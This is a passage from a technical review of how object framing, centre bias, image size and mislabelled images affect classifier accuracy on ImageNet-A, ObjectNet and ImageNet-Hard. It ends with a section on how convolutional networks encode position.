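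The detector and the classifier differ in more than their ability to locate objects. The detector received images of 800 by 600 pixels, while the classifier received images of 224 by 224, and the detector had trained on the object boxes available for part of ImageNet. Its output was also limited to the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, which is an advantage unless the classifier's was too. Li and colleagues addressed the difference in image size by training the classifier for ten more rounds on the larger images. Its accuracy rose to 7.43%, still about 15 points below the detector's.

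Li and colleagues' test with EfficientNet-B7, one of the strongest classifiers of the time, is cleaner. They lacked the resources to build a detector around it, so they let the ResNeXt-101 detector propose regions, kept the 20 most promising, ran EfficientNet-B7 on each, and used its most confident answer. Accuracy rose from 38.09% to 45.74%, though the classifier was unchanged and nobody told it where the object was. A version trained with AdvProp, a method that adds deliberately distorted images to the training set, rose from 44.70% to 53.95%. They believed this was the best result for a model trained only on ImageNet. They discarded regions very close to the edge of the image, so the procedure relies a little on photographer bias.

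A detector sometimes proposes the wrong region, so these gains could understate the gains from knowing exactly where the object is. Li and colleagues therefore also asked ten volunteers to draw boxes by hand. They removed 127 images that showed several kinds of object or that the volunteers could not recognise even with the label, which left 7,373 crops. The last column below gives the gain as a share of the network's errors on whole images.

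| Network | Whole image (%) | Cropped to object (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 | 25.2 | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81 | 29.42 | 24.6 | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 | 29.0 | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17 | 38.03 | 23.9 | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 | 11.2 | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 | 14.9 | 27% |

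EfficientNet gained fewer percentage points, partly because it had fewer errors left to remove. Li and colleagues also gave it smaller inputs for the crops (400 pixels a side) than for the whole images (600), to limit how much cropping enlarged the objects.

Models usually score 90% or more on ImageNet's own pictures of these 200 classes. Against that baseline, ResNeXt-101 lost at least 84 points on ImageNet-A, and cropping restored 29 of them, about a third. Cropping restored about a fifth of EfficientNet-B7's loss. These shares are close to the range of a quarter to a third for ObjectNet, but the two test sets have little in common and the agreement may be partly luck.

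The results for models with "SE" in their names also fit the idea that the surroundings are the problem. "SE" stands for a module that uses a summary of the whole image to strengthen some of the network's features and weaken others. The module helped the plain classifiers, raising ResNeXt-101 from 5.85% to 14.17%, but made almost no difference in the detectors (22.31% without it, 22.17% with it). Li and colleagues suggest that the module and the detector both reduce the influence of the background, so the module adds little to a detector.

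### Removing the background or enlarging the object

Li and colleagues noticed that their crops enlarged the objects as well as removing the background, and they tried to separate the two effects for ResNet-50. The ideal test would shrink the whole photograph to 224 by 224 pixels as usual, cut out the object, and give the network the cut-out without enlarging it. If accuracy rose, enlargement could not be the reason.

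But ResNet-50, as they used it, accepted only inputs of 224, 112, 56, 28 or 14 pixels a side. So they sorted the objects into five groups by the longer side of the box and used the smallest input that would hold each group. For example, an object of 107 by 73 pixels went into an input of 112 by 112. They then repeated the test with all inputs twice as large.

| Longer side of object (pixels) | Images | Input side | Accuracy (%) | Images correct | Accuracy with doubled input (%) |
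|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 112 | 2,140 | 224 | 11.92 | 255 | 13.83 |
| Over 56, up to 112 | 2,213 | 112 | 23.77 | 526 | 30.95 |
| Over 28, up to 56 | 2,034 | 56 | 19.71 | 401 | 37.61 |
| Over 14, up to 28 | 868 | 28 | 7.60 | 66 | 27.53 |
| Up to 14 | 118 | 14 | 0.85 | 1 | 6.78 |
| All | 7,373 | | 16.94 | 1,249 | 27.03 |

The number of correct images can be calculated from the other columns, and 1,249 out of 7,373 is 16.94%. The paper's text gives 11.92% for the 112-pixel group, which is the figure for the group above it in the table. With that number the total would be only 13.4%, so the mistake is in the text.

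Accuracy rises from 0% to 16.94%, then to 25.17% when all crops fill a 224-pixel input. Li and colleagues concluded that the first rise comes mainly from removing the background and the second mainly from enlarging the object. If so, removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

The split is only approximate. An object whose longer side is 57 pixels almost doubles in size to fit the 112-pixel input, so the first step includes some enlargement. There is also an error in the other direction, because a network trained on 224-pixel images performs poorly on tiny inputs. ResNet-50 eventually reduces a 224-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, but a 28-pixel input to a single position. This may contribute as much to the low scores in the bottom rows as the size of the objects does. It's hard to say which error is larger.

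In 41% of the images, the object's longer side is at most a quarter of the image's side, so the object fills no more than about 6% of the area. ResNet-50 got about 15% of these 3,020 small objects right near their original size and about 34% with the doubled input. When every crop filled a 224-pixel input, it got about 30% of them right, a figure obtained by subtracting the first two groups from the total. So doubling the small objects seems to bring all the benefit that enlargement can bring. Small objects also account for about three quarters of the extra images that the network got right through enlargement.

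Large objects show the opposite pattern. For the 2,140 images (29% of the set) in which the object already spans more than half of the picture, cropping lifted accuracy only to 11.92%, half as much as in the next group. The makers had deleted every photograph the filter model recognised, which probably removed most ordinary-looking large objects. Those that remain are more likely to be hard for some other reason, such as a strange angle or an unusual form, so framing can explain little of their difficulty.

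Li and colleagues call what they removed "background interference", which suggests a misleading scene. The background can also do harm by dilution, even if it resembles no class in particular. This follows from the way a ResNet averages its features over the whole image. Let *s* be the share of image positions that fall on the object. Let *a* be the average lead of the correct label over its nearest rival at those positions, and *b* its average lead at the remaining ones, which is usually negative. The correct label's overall lead is then approximately

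lead = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*,

and the network answers correctly if the lead is positive. Suppose a fox fills 5% of the picture, with *a* = 10 and *b* = −1. The lead is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, so the answer is wrong, although the evidence from the fox itself is strong. After a crop in which the fox fills 60% of the input, the lead is 6 − 0.4 = 5.6. The fox does not need to grow by a single pixel for this to happen. (The formula is approximate because each position also takes in some of its surroundings.)

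The formula predicts that a larger input alone should help little if the framing stays the same, because *s* does not change. Li and colleagues' results for classifiers with 800-by-600 inputs match this prediction. The three that were not versions of the filter model gained between 1.1 and 1.6 points, even though their objects covered roughly ten times as many pixels. However, those networks had also trained on larger images, so the objects were as small as before relative to their training data. The test therefore shows that extra detail helps little, but it does not show what a larger apparent size would do.

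### Blanking out the background

If the formula is roughly right, painting the background grey should help much less than cropping, because the object still takes up 5% of the picture and only *b* changes. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) ran a similar test on ImageNet-A in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*. They removed the background from every image and tested the same ResNet-50 that had helped to choose the images. Accuracy rose from 0% to 2.8%, compared with 16.94% for the small crops of Li and colleagues and 25.17% for the enlarged ones.

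Ryali and colleagues took the 2.8 points as a sign that misleading backgrounds are part of what makes ImageNet-A difficult, but most or all of those points could be due to how the images were selected. The filter model starts from zero, so almost any change to the input will make it get some images right. The freshly trained ResNet-50 got about 2.2% even on the *unaltered* images, because its mistakes are slightly different from the filter model's.

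Networks that had no part in the selection give a better estimate of framing's effect. Ryali and colleagues tested three self-supervised networks, which learn features from unlabelled photographs and need labels only for a final layer. They tested each in a version with shorter training and one with longer training. All six versions did worse on the foregrounds alone, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. For example, the longer-trained version of BYOL fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. Ryali and colleagues think that these networks may depend too much on backgrounds. With scores this low, the drop could equally have occurred because the altered images were bad pictures.

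The 2.8 points may be unreliable because a program made the cut-outs by marking whatever stands out most in a picture. In a cluttered scene, this may well be something other than the labelled object. If the program keeps a garden chair and erases the lynx named in the label, no classifier can recognise the lynx. The volunteers in Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, knew which object they were looking for. Ryali and colleagues warn that ImageNet-A is difficult for such programs and advise treating the 2.8 points with caution.

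Blank backgrounds are also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs. Ryali and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-9, a set of ordinary ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. A standard ResNet-50 fell from 95.6% to 86.8% when only the foreground remained, and the three self-supervised networks with shorter training lost between 11 and 18 points. Some of that loss comes from removing helpful surroundings, such as water around a fish. A rectangular crop, by contrast, keeps a little of the natural scene around the object.

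A smaller experiment by Borji avoids both problems. He took 1,000 COCO images from ten classes, which already had hand-traced object outlines, and trained three copies of a small network, ResNet-18, on whole images, on boxes, and on cut-outs against a dark background. Tested on the same kind of image they were trained on, the copies scored 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%. Cropping to the box added 11 points, and blanking out the remaining background added another 2.3. The second gain amounts to seven of the 300 test images and could easily be chance.

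*The Bare Necessities* (2024), a study of labeling objects in 3D scene maps with CLIP, likewise reports that masking the background did no better than a suitably scaled crop. Accuracy in that study was only about 11%, so it is weak evidence by itself. Still, these results and the formula both suggest that how much of the input the object fills matters most, and that the exact content of the remaining background matters less. The foreground-only test left the object's share of the picture unchanged, so it is poor evidence against a large framing effect.

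Image selection also affects the cropping gains. The images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so changing the input in any way would raise its accuracy, perhaps by two or three points. Its rise from 0% to 25.17% includes those points, and Li and colleagues count them all in the first step of their calculation, which they attribute to the background. The two ResNeXt networks were not used to select the images and gained 25 and 29 points, so selection cannot explain most of the effect. But their designs are close to ResNet-50's and they fail on nearly all the same images, so selection may account for some of their gains too. EfficientNet-B7 has a more distinct design and gained 11 to 15 points, which is probably the fairest estimate in the table.

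### What remains when the framing matches ImageNet

Cropping test images tightly to the object removes more background than a fair comparison requires, because ImageNet photographs contain background too. On average, a volleyball fills 12% of an ImageNet picture of its class, and a red fox fills 68%. Neither Borji nor Li and colleagues cropped the ImageNet pictures, so they compared cropped test images with uncropped ImageNet pictures.

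Li and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison with a new test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, which they built from their crops in three steps.

1. They dropped every image in which the object's share of the picture was less than an eighth of the ImageNet average for its class. Such objects would have needed too much enlargement.
2. They ran a ResNet-50 on the cropped objects and dropped those that it recognised.
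3. They trimmed the background of the remaining images until the object's share was close to the class average on ImageNet.

This left 3,286 images. EfficientNet-B7 scored 36.33% on them, compared with 28.61% on the same photographs with their original framing. With the new framing, the score of the version trained with AdvProp rose from 35.48% to 49.57%. Across the five networks not used as the filter, the new framing raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

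To find out how hard ImageNet-A-Plus is for people, Li and colleagues trained four volunteers on three example pictures from each of the 200 classes. Two failed a qualifying test that required 90% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The other two labelled a random sample of 600 ImageNet-A-Plus images and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. They often got different images wrong, and at least one of them was right on 553 of the 600 (92%).

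The best network was therefore still nearly 30 points behind the people on pictures where the objects were about as large as usual. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments for the makers' interpretation. The mistakes also look like failures of recognition. ResNet-50 called a chameleon a lynx, a red fox a flamingo, and a monarch butterfly behind gauze an apron. Li and colleagues attributed errors like the first two to the animals' unusual shape.

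The second step, however, makes the gap look larger than it would be for ImageNet-A as a whole. By removing every image that a ResNet-50 could recognise once it was cropped, Li and colleagues removed many of the images that were difficult only because of their framing. Even before cropping, the remaining images were harder than average for EfficientNet-B7, which scored 28.61% on them and 38.09% on the full set. ImageNet-A-Plus is a sensible test of whether a model can recognise unusual objects, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of ImageNet-A's difficulty is due to such objects. The 7,373 unfiltered crops are better for that purpose. The best network reached 59.63% on those crops, but nobody tested people on them.

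### The age of the evidence

The classifiers in these cropping tests all date from between 2012 and 2020 and are far behind current models. Even the large CLIP model that Taesiri and colleagues tested in 2023 got 71% on ImageNet-A without using boxes. No one seems to have published a repeat of Borji's or Li and colleagues' tests with models from 2025 or 2026. Strong models must gain fewer points from cropping, as a model that gets 71% right cannot gain more than 29. If cropping removed the same share of errors as it did in 2021, between 18% and 31%, such a model would gain 5 to 9 points. But that share may have changed. If newer models have improved mainly at coping with small objects, little of the framing effect would be left, whereas if they have improved mainly at recognising unusual ones, framing would explain a larger share of the remaining errors.

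The closest recent work uses ordinary ImageNet images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images and drew boxes around the objects in them. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the images show objects from more than one class. To give each image one correct answer, they also tested models on crops that each contain a single labelled object and a margin around it.

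Volkov and colleagues report that ImageNet's labelling problems carry over to the test sets derived from it, in which they include ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Some of the errors that remain after cropping may therefore come from the labels or from overlapping classes. When the team first asked annotators to mark every object they could find, some objects spanned only a few dozen pixels, and people could recognise them only from the surroundings. A tight crop removes the best evidence for identifying such objects, which limits how much cropping can help. The 118 smallest objects in ImageNet-A may be similar, since ResNet-50 recognised only eight of them even with the doubled input.

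The new boxes allow a better experiment. Researchers could crop ordinary ImageNet pictures and the robustness sets in the same way, with the same margin, and compare a current model's accuracy on the two. If cropping also raises accuracy on the ImageNet pictures, the older experiments have overstated framing's share of the drop. If cropping lowers accuracy on those pictures by removing helpful surroundings, the older experiments have understated that share.

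## Whether the test sets reward looking at the centre

In the cropping experiments, a person or a detector had to find the object first. A cruder method is to enlarge the middle of every image without checking what is there. This can raise accuracy a lot only if the labelled objects usually lie near the middle, so it tests for centre bias, meaning that the evidence for the label lies mostly in the middle of a dataset's images. Taesiri and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as part of a larger study of how zooming affects six classifiers. Five were trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, a network from 2012, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which splits the image into small patches and relates them to one another. The sixth was CLIP ViT-L/14, the large CLIP model whose scores appeared earlier.

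### 324 views of every image

The study's basic procedure has three steps.

1. Resize the photograph, keeping its proportions, so that its shorter side measures *S* pixels.
2. Divide it into a grid of three by three cells.
3. Cut out a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the middle of each cell, filling any part that lies outside the photograph with black.

Taesiri's team used 36 values of *S*, from 10 to 1,024, so each image yields 36 × 9 = 324 views. One view covers about 5% of a square photograph at the largest value, while the whole photograph is a speck on a black background at the smallest. An image counts as solved if the classifier gets at least one of its 324 views right. The share of solved images is the model's upper-bound accuracy, the score it would get if somebody always picked the best view.

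| Classifier | ImageNet: one view (%) | ImageNet: upper bound (%) | ImageNet-A: one view (%) | ImageNet-A: upper bound (%) | ObjectNet: one view (%) | ObjectNet: upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 90.03 | 1.75 | 42.23 | 14.23 | 59.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 96.78 | 0.21 | 66.68 | 36.18 | 76.83 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 97.19 | 9.64 | 78.03 | 30.89 | 79.28 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 96.78 | 71.28 | 98.45 | 66.32 | 93.13 |

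AlexNet's upper bound on ImageNet is higher than the 87.8% ordinary accuracy of a leading network from 2022. Taesiri and colleagues cite this to support their suggestion that newer networks may mainly be better at zooming.

The upper bound is weak evidence for this, because the procedure uses the label to choose the view. Any classifier gains from having 324 tries, even one that guesses. ImageNet-A has 200 classes, so a program that guessed a different class each time would reach 100% within 200 tries. If it guessed at random and could repeat classes, it would reach 1 − (199/200)³²⁴, or about 80%, in 324 tries. ResNet-50 stays below both figures, presumably because it gives the same wrong answer for many views of an image.

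The number of tries also makes a large difference in a test where Taesiri and colleagues covered the main object in ImageNet photographs, leaving only the background. ResNet-50 got 6% of these images right with a single view. Its upper bound, which counts an image as right if any of many views is classified correctly, was 30%. The researchers conclude that backgrounds carry information about the class, which is surely true, but a few hundred guesses among 1,000 classes would also get about 30%.

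Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, repeated the 324-view procedure on ImageNet's validation images, using new labels from Volkov and colleagues to separate images whose original label is right from those whose original label is wrong. Among the images that ResNet-50 had misclassified in the ordinary central view, at least one of the 324 views produced the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled images and 78% of the mislabelled ones. Nothing in the mislabelled images belongs to the labelled class, so a "solved" image has often not been recognised. Guo suggests that in these cases some crop happens to frame a similar object.

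Differences between models are more informative, since every model gets the same tries. AlexNet classifies 42% of ImageNet-A images correctly in at least one try, and CLIP classifies 98%. Newer models must be better at something besides zooming, because AlexNet fails on most of these images at every zoom and position tried.

Taesiri and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of views that would solve the same images. Their program repeatedly picked the view that solved the most remaining images, and needed 229 views on average. With the first 36 picks, ResNet-50's upper bound on ImageNet-A was 55.68%, against 18% for 36 different guesses. The picks are clearly better than arbitrary tries, but the program chose them using the labels of the same images, so the upper bound is still somewhat inflated. About 27% of the first 36 picks were centred on the middle of the image, compared with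 the 11% expected if all nine positions were equally useful.

### Comparing the nine positions

To measure centre bias, the team calculated the upper bound separately for each grid position. Each position gets a similar number of tries, so comparing positions largely cancels the inflation. For ResNet-50, the central position was the best on every dataset. It beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but by 1 to 5 points on the other sets. These include ImageNet itself, ImageNet-R (artworks, toys and other renditions of objects) and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings).

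These gaps are approximate. The team used the reduced sets of views, about 25 per position on average. If the reduction removed more views from the corners than from the middle, the middle had a small advantage. The smallest values of *S*, on the other hand, make the gaps look smaller than they are. When a square photograph is resized to 128 pixels or less, all nine views contain the entire picture, so an image solved at that size usually counts as solved for several positions or all of them.

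The gap also depends on object size. If a drawing of a hammer is perfectly centred and fills the page, part of the hammer appears in all nine views, so the central view has little advantage. The small gap on ImageNet may therefore only mean that its objects are larger than those in ImageNet-A, not that they are less centred. ResNet-50 also solves nearly all ImageNet photographs at one position or another, which leaves little room for differences.

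The gap is large only when objects are in the middle of the image and small enough to be missed from elsewhere. ImageNet-A fits this description, since Li and colleagues' boxes showed that many of its objects are small. The gap therefore reflects both position and size, which is acceptable if the question is what a model could exploit. A network that ignores the outer parts of the image gains most when the object is small and central, because it then discards a lot of clutter and none of the object.

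### The shape of ObjectNet's photographs

Taesiri and colleagues attribute the gap on ObjectNet to workers having taken the photographs with phones, in tall 2:3 or 9:16 formats. They do not explain their reasoning, but we can calculate where the views fall from their published code. With *S* = 256, a 9:16 photograph measures 256 by 455 pixels, and its midpoint is about 228 pixels from the top.

| Row of the grid | Middle of the view (pixels from top) | Part of the photograph in the view (pixels from top) |
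|---|---|---|
| Top | 75 | 0 to 187 |
| Middle | 226 | 114 to 338 |
| Bottom | 377 | 265 to 455 |

The top row of views ends about 40 pixels above the midpoint, and the bottom row begins about 38 pixels below it. A teapot 75 pixels tall (a sixth of the photograph's height) in the exact middle is therefore missing from six of the nine views. The three views in the middle row all contain at least part of it, because they overlap heavily and the photograph is narrow. In a square photograph with the same *S*, all nine views contain the midpoint.

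Neighbouring rows are a third of the photograph's height apart, and a view extends 112 pixels above and below its middle. The top and bottom rows therefore miss the photograph's midpoint once the resized photograph is more than 336 pixels tall. A square photograph reaches this height at *S* = 336 and a 9:16 photograph at *S* = 189. Of the 36 values of *S*, 15 are below 336 and only 8 are below 189, so the six outer views of a tall photograph have fewer chances to include a centred object than those of a square one.

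The tall shape can widen the gap but cannot create it. If workers had placed teapots near the top or bottom as often as in the middle, the outer rows would have done about as well as the central one. The result supports Barbu and colleagues' remark that ObjectNet's objects are strongly centred. The explanation based on shape also doesn't obviously carry over to ImageNet-A, whose internet photographs show a slightly larger gap.

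Ten-crop testing provides evidence of centre bias without using the label to pick views. It averages a network's outputs over the usual ten crops, eight of which come from the corners of the image. On ImageNet, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.75% to 77.43%, but on ObjectNet it lowered accuracy from 36.18% to 29.86%. The other four ImageNet-trained networks lost between 4.7 and 6.6 points on ObjectNet. The corners of an ObjectNet photograph evidently contain little of the object and much that misleads the network. Averaging these ten crops would probably have reduced Barbu and colleagues' scores, so it is less likely that they got higher scores than Borji by combining several crops.

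The corners might mislead models because these photographs show more objects than ImageNet's do. Taesiri and colleagues counted the objects with a detector that can search for 1,203 kinds. ImageNet-A clearly had more objects per picture than ImageNet did for the same classes. For ObjectNet, the difference was barely significant (p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 at two settings of the detector). With thousands of photographs on each side, such a marginal result suggests a small difference, so it only weakly supports Borji's impression that ObjectNet's photographs show more objects.

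### Zooming to the centre without looking

The most direct test of centre bias is the blind centre zoom. The software enlarges the photograph more than usual and keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels, whatever they contain. On ImageNet-A, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.58%. The figure is slightly inflated if Taesiri's team picked the best of several zoom settings, but they did not use the labels to choose a view for each image.

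The blind zoom gets well over half of the 25.17% that ResNet-50 reached with Li and colleagues' hand-drawn boxes. It would be expected to do badly if objects were spread evenly over the picture. At *S* = 448, for example, the crop covers a quarter of a square photograph and a sixth of a 3:2 photograph, so it would then miss an object's midpoint at least three times out of four.

The starting point for this gain is a little uncertain. Taesiri and colleagues give ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-A as 0.09% in their introduction, 0.21% in their main results and 0.17% in a later comparison, where they attribute small variations to different software versions. These percentages correspond to 7, 16 and 13 correct answers out of 7,500 images. The gain is between 14.4 and 14.5 points whichever figure is right.

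Selection is a more serious worry, because the images in ImageNet-A were filtered using ResNet-50 but not ViT-B/32. The team tested both networks on several groups of views, each time taking the most confident answer from the group.

| Views used on ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view only | 0.21 | 9.64 |
| Zoomed-out views (*S* below 224) | 2.79 | 7.79 |
| Views at *S* = 224 | 3.04 | 8.12 |
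| Zoomed-in views (*S* above 224) | 16.11 | 24.69 |

The two middle rows show the effect of changing the framing without enlarging the object beyond its usual size. ResNet-50 gains 2.6 to 2.8 points, which is a fair estimate of how much it gains because the images were chosen from its own mistakes. ViT-B/32 loses 1.5 to 1.9 points. Zooming in helps both networks by 15 to 16 points, so selection can account for only a small part of the benefit.

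However, the detailed results in Taesiri and colleagues' paper show that the 24.69% for ViT-B/32 comes from combining more than a hundred zoomed-in views from across the grid, although their discussion describes it as what one gets by "simply zooming to the center". The result shows that ViT-B/32 does better when the objects are larger and less surrounded by clutter, but not that the objects are in the middle.

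In a separate, more relevant experiment, the team gave each network one central view per image at 11 zoom settings, with *S* between 128 and 448. All five ImageNet-trained networks, including ViT-B/32, improved on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as the zoom increased. Because each network saw only one central view, the gains can't come from searching the picture for the object. This is good evidence that concentrating on the middle of the image raises a model's score on both datasets.

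The 24.69% is still striking because it required no training. Taesiri and colleagues compare it with 24.1% for Robust ViT, a 2022 method that makes vision transformers more robust by training them further to adjust which parts of the image they rely on. They quote that figure from another paper, so the two methods may not have started from the same network. Even so, a score of about 24% on ImageNet-A is not enough to show that a new method recognises unusual objects better, since zooming alone can achieve a similar score.

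On ObjectNet, combining zoomed-in views from across the grid achieved much less. ViT-B/32 gained 2 points and ResNet-50 lost 1.6. This fits the ten-crop result, because the off-centre views add confident predictions of other objects in the room, such as the microwave beside the teapot.

### CLIP and the centre zoom

CLIP was the exception. Its accuracy on both datasets was highest near the usual setting of *S* = 256 and fell when the team zoomed the central view in or out. Taesiri and colleagues suggest two explanations. CLIP may already focus on the right region of the image, so that zooming only interferes, or it may need some background around an object and have trouble naming one in a tight crop, as earlier research had found. They do not determine whether such a preference would come from CLIP's image encoder or its text encoder.

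The first explanation doesn't easily account for the size of the loss. If CLIP already ignored the surroundings, removing them should make little difference until the crop cut into the object. The explanation also doesn't fit well with CLIP's results on several views. Taking the most confident answer from the zoomed-in views raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 71.28% to 76.57%, and doing the same with the usual ten crops raised it to 78.25%. So CLIP could name some objects in another view that it missed in the standard one. On ObjectNet, though, the zoomed-in views lowered its accuracy from 66.32% to 60.20%.

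Differences in starting accuracy may explain some of the contrast between CLIP and the other networks. Suppose that zooming in cuts off part of the object and ruins one in ten of the answers a network used to get right. On ImageNet-A, CLIP would then lose 7 points and ResNet-50 only 0.02, because ResNet-50 had almost no right answers to lose. CLIP also has fewer errors left for the zoom to correct. Starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, since ResNet-50 had many right answers to lose on ObjectNet and still gained from the centre zoom there. But it does affect how a network responds to zooming, so CLIP's decline is not good evidence that it zooms internally.

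### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues wanted a test in which better zooming would not help. They ran the 324-view procedure with CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and five related sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and kept only the images that CLIP got wrong in every view. They also added ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as fog or noise. This produced 13,925 candidates.

People then checked the labels. The team removed 295 obviously unusable images, such as entirely black ones. The first author flagged another 3,133 as doubtful, and the team removed 2,280 of these after 41 students voted on them. Finally, the team dropped 370 images from classes that are hard to tell apart even in principle, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10,980 images make up ImageNet-Hard, and a model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each.

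The 2023 scores were low:

| Classifier | Side of input (pixels) | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 224 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 14.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 18.52 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 600 | 23.20 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 800 | 39.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 1.86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input | 336 | 2.02 |
| Best of 68 OpenCLIP models | 224 | 15.93 |

CLIP scores close to zero on ImageNet-Hard because of how the images were filtered, just as ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-A. AlexNet scores four times as high as CLIP, although CLIP is far better on every dataset from which the images came. The filter also seems to lower the scores of models trained in the same way as CLIP. The best of the publicly available OpenCLIP models, which are trained this way, scores barely higher than ResNet-50. So ImageNet-Hard can't fairly rank models that match images with text against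 models trained on ImageNet.

The filter also changed what kind of images the test contains. CLIP solved all but 1.55% of ImageNet-A, so only about 116 ImageNet-A images were eligible. When Guo drew 600 ImageNet-Hard images at random, 323 came from ImageNet (some with artificial damage), 180 were sketches, 77 came from ObjectNet, and 6 came from ImageNet-A.

Framing can still affect the scores. Researchers normally test a model on ImageNet-Hard with one ordinary view per image, so a small object in a wide scene stays small. CLIP failed in all 324 views, but a differently trained network might succeed in some of them. Taesiri's team noticed that models with larger inputs tended to do better, perhaps partly because small objects keep more detail. But EfficientNet-L2 also differs from the others in its size and training, so the cause is uncertain.

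Wrong labels are a bigger problem. If a picture's label is wrong, a classifier that correctly names what is in it is marked wrong, usually however the picture is cropped. A filter that keeps only persistent failures therefore collects labelling mistakes. Taesiri and colleagues knew that some mislabelled images remained after their checks, and estimated the share at 14.7% by inspecting images themselves.

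Guo arrives at a much higher figure, about 36% for the whole benchmark. He first applied the filter to ImageNet's validation images without human checking. It kept 3.3% of them, and 54% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all validation images. He then matched 5,646 ImageNet-Hard images to their ImageNet originals and compared the accepted answers with the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. For 32% of the images with a clear verdict, none of the accepted answers was correct. For the other sources, he relied on a single volunteer, who could decide on 143 images and judged 41% of their labels wrong. He weighted these figures by source to get the overall 36%.

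That number is less certain than the 32%, because part of it comes from one person, who marked many images as unclear. Labels are also partly a matter of judgement. For 14% of images, the two large relabellings of ImageNet differ on whether the original label is right, though using the older one would make the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard even higher. ImageNet-A doesn't seem to have this problem. The same volunteer found 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet, perhaps because Hendrycks and colleagues' students had picked only clear images.

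EfficientNet-L2's 39.00% is still the highest score for the whole of ImageNet-Hard in Taesiri and colleagues' code repository, and nobody seems to have published a higher one. Guo tested 103 newer and older models on the half that comes from ImageNet, and the best scored 62.5%. This cannot be compared directly with the 39.00%, because sketches and ObjectNet photographs make up most of the other half. But 62.5% is already close to the limit set by the labels. If 32% of the images have no correct label, a model that only named things in the picture could score at most 68%.

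The images remain difficult even after their labels are corrected. Guo rescored the same model on the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only classes that the annotators had found there. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained points for right answers that had been marked wrong, but lost almost as many for answers that had matched a wrong label. Corrections can matter more when comparing different kinds of model. For 22 models that match images with text, effective robustness (accuracy above what their ordinary test accuracy would predict) rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points after Guo corrected the answers for the whole benchmark, partly by using two AI systems as judges. On the half that people had relabelled, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative, as one would expect if the filter had selected images that are especially hard for such models.

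## Whether classifiers depend on an object's position and size

Zooming to the centre raises most classifiers' scores on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but it cannot show whether a network would have missed the same object near the edge. Since 2020, several teams have tested this more directly by moving or shrinking an object within an image. Their estimates of the effect of position range from zero to about 70 points, while their estimates of the effect of size agree much more closely. The way networks process an image helps explain both results.

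### How the edges of an image reveal position

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each filter at each position. The weights are the same everywhere, so a kettle on the left produces the same responses as a kettle on the right, but in a different place. The network then averages each feature over the whole image, which discards its location. In theory, moving the kettle should not change the classification.

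The edges spoil this. A filter five pixels wide, centred on the first pixel of a row, extends two pixels beyond the image. The software normally fills the gap with zeros, a practice called zero padding. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, worked out how many of a filter's weights each pixel meets. For a filter that is 2*k* + 1 pixels wide, the pixel in position *a*, counted from the edge, meets

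*a* + *k* weights if *a* ≤ *k*, and all 2*k* + 1 weights further in.

With a width of five (*k* = 2), the first pixel meets three weights, the second meets four, and the third meets all five.

A network can detect position because its filters treat pixels near the image border unevenly. For example, a filter whose only non-zero weight copies the pixel two places to the left shifts the whole picture two pixels to the right, so the last two columns are lost. A bright dot in the first column produces a response, but a dot in the last column produces none. The highest response over the whole image is therefore enough to tell which side the dot was on. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single five-by-five filter to tell whether a patch lay at the top left or the bottom right, and it classified every image correctly even though the patches were identical.

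Each additional layer carries the edge effect further inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small ImageNet pictures at one of two positions on a black canvas and surrounded the canvas with increasingly wide black borders. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard 224-pixel input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can reach the whole image. However, it may travel further through a plain black border than through a cluttered photograph.

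In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained only to classify ImageNet pictures also encode position. They froze the networks and trained one small extra layer to predict, from the networks' features, how far to the right each pixel lies. On natural photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 0.93 for ResNet-152. It was only 0.01 when the extra layer was applied directly to the pixels. The correlation was also higher with features from VGG16's last block of layers (0.66) than with features from its first (0.10).

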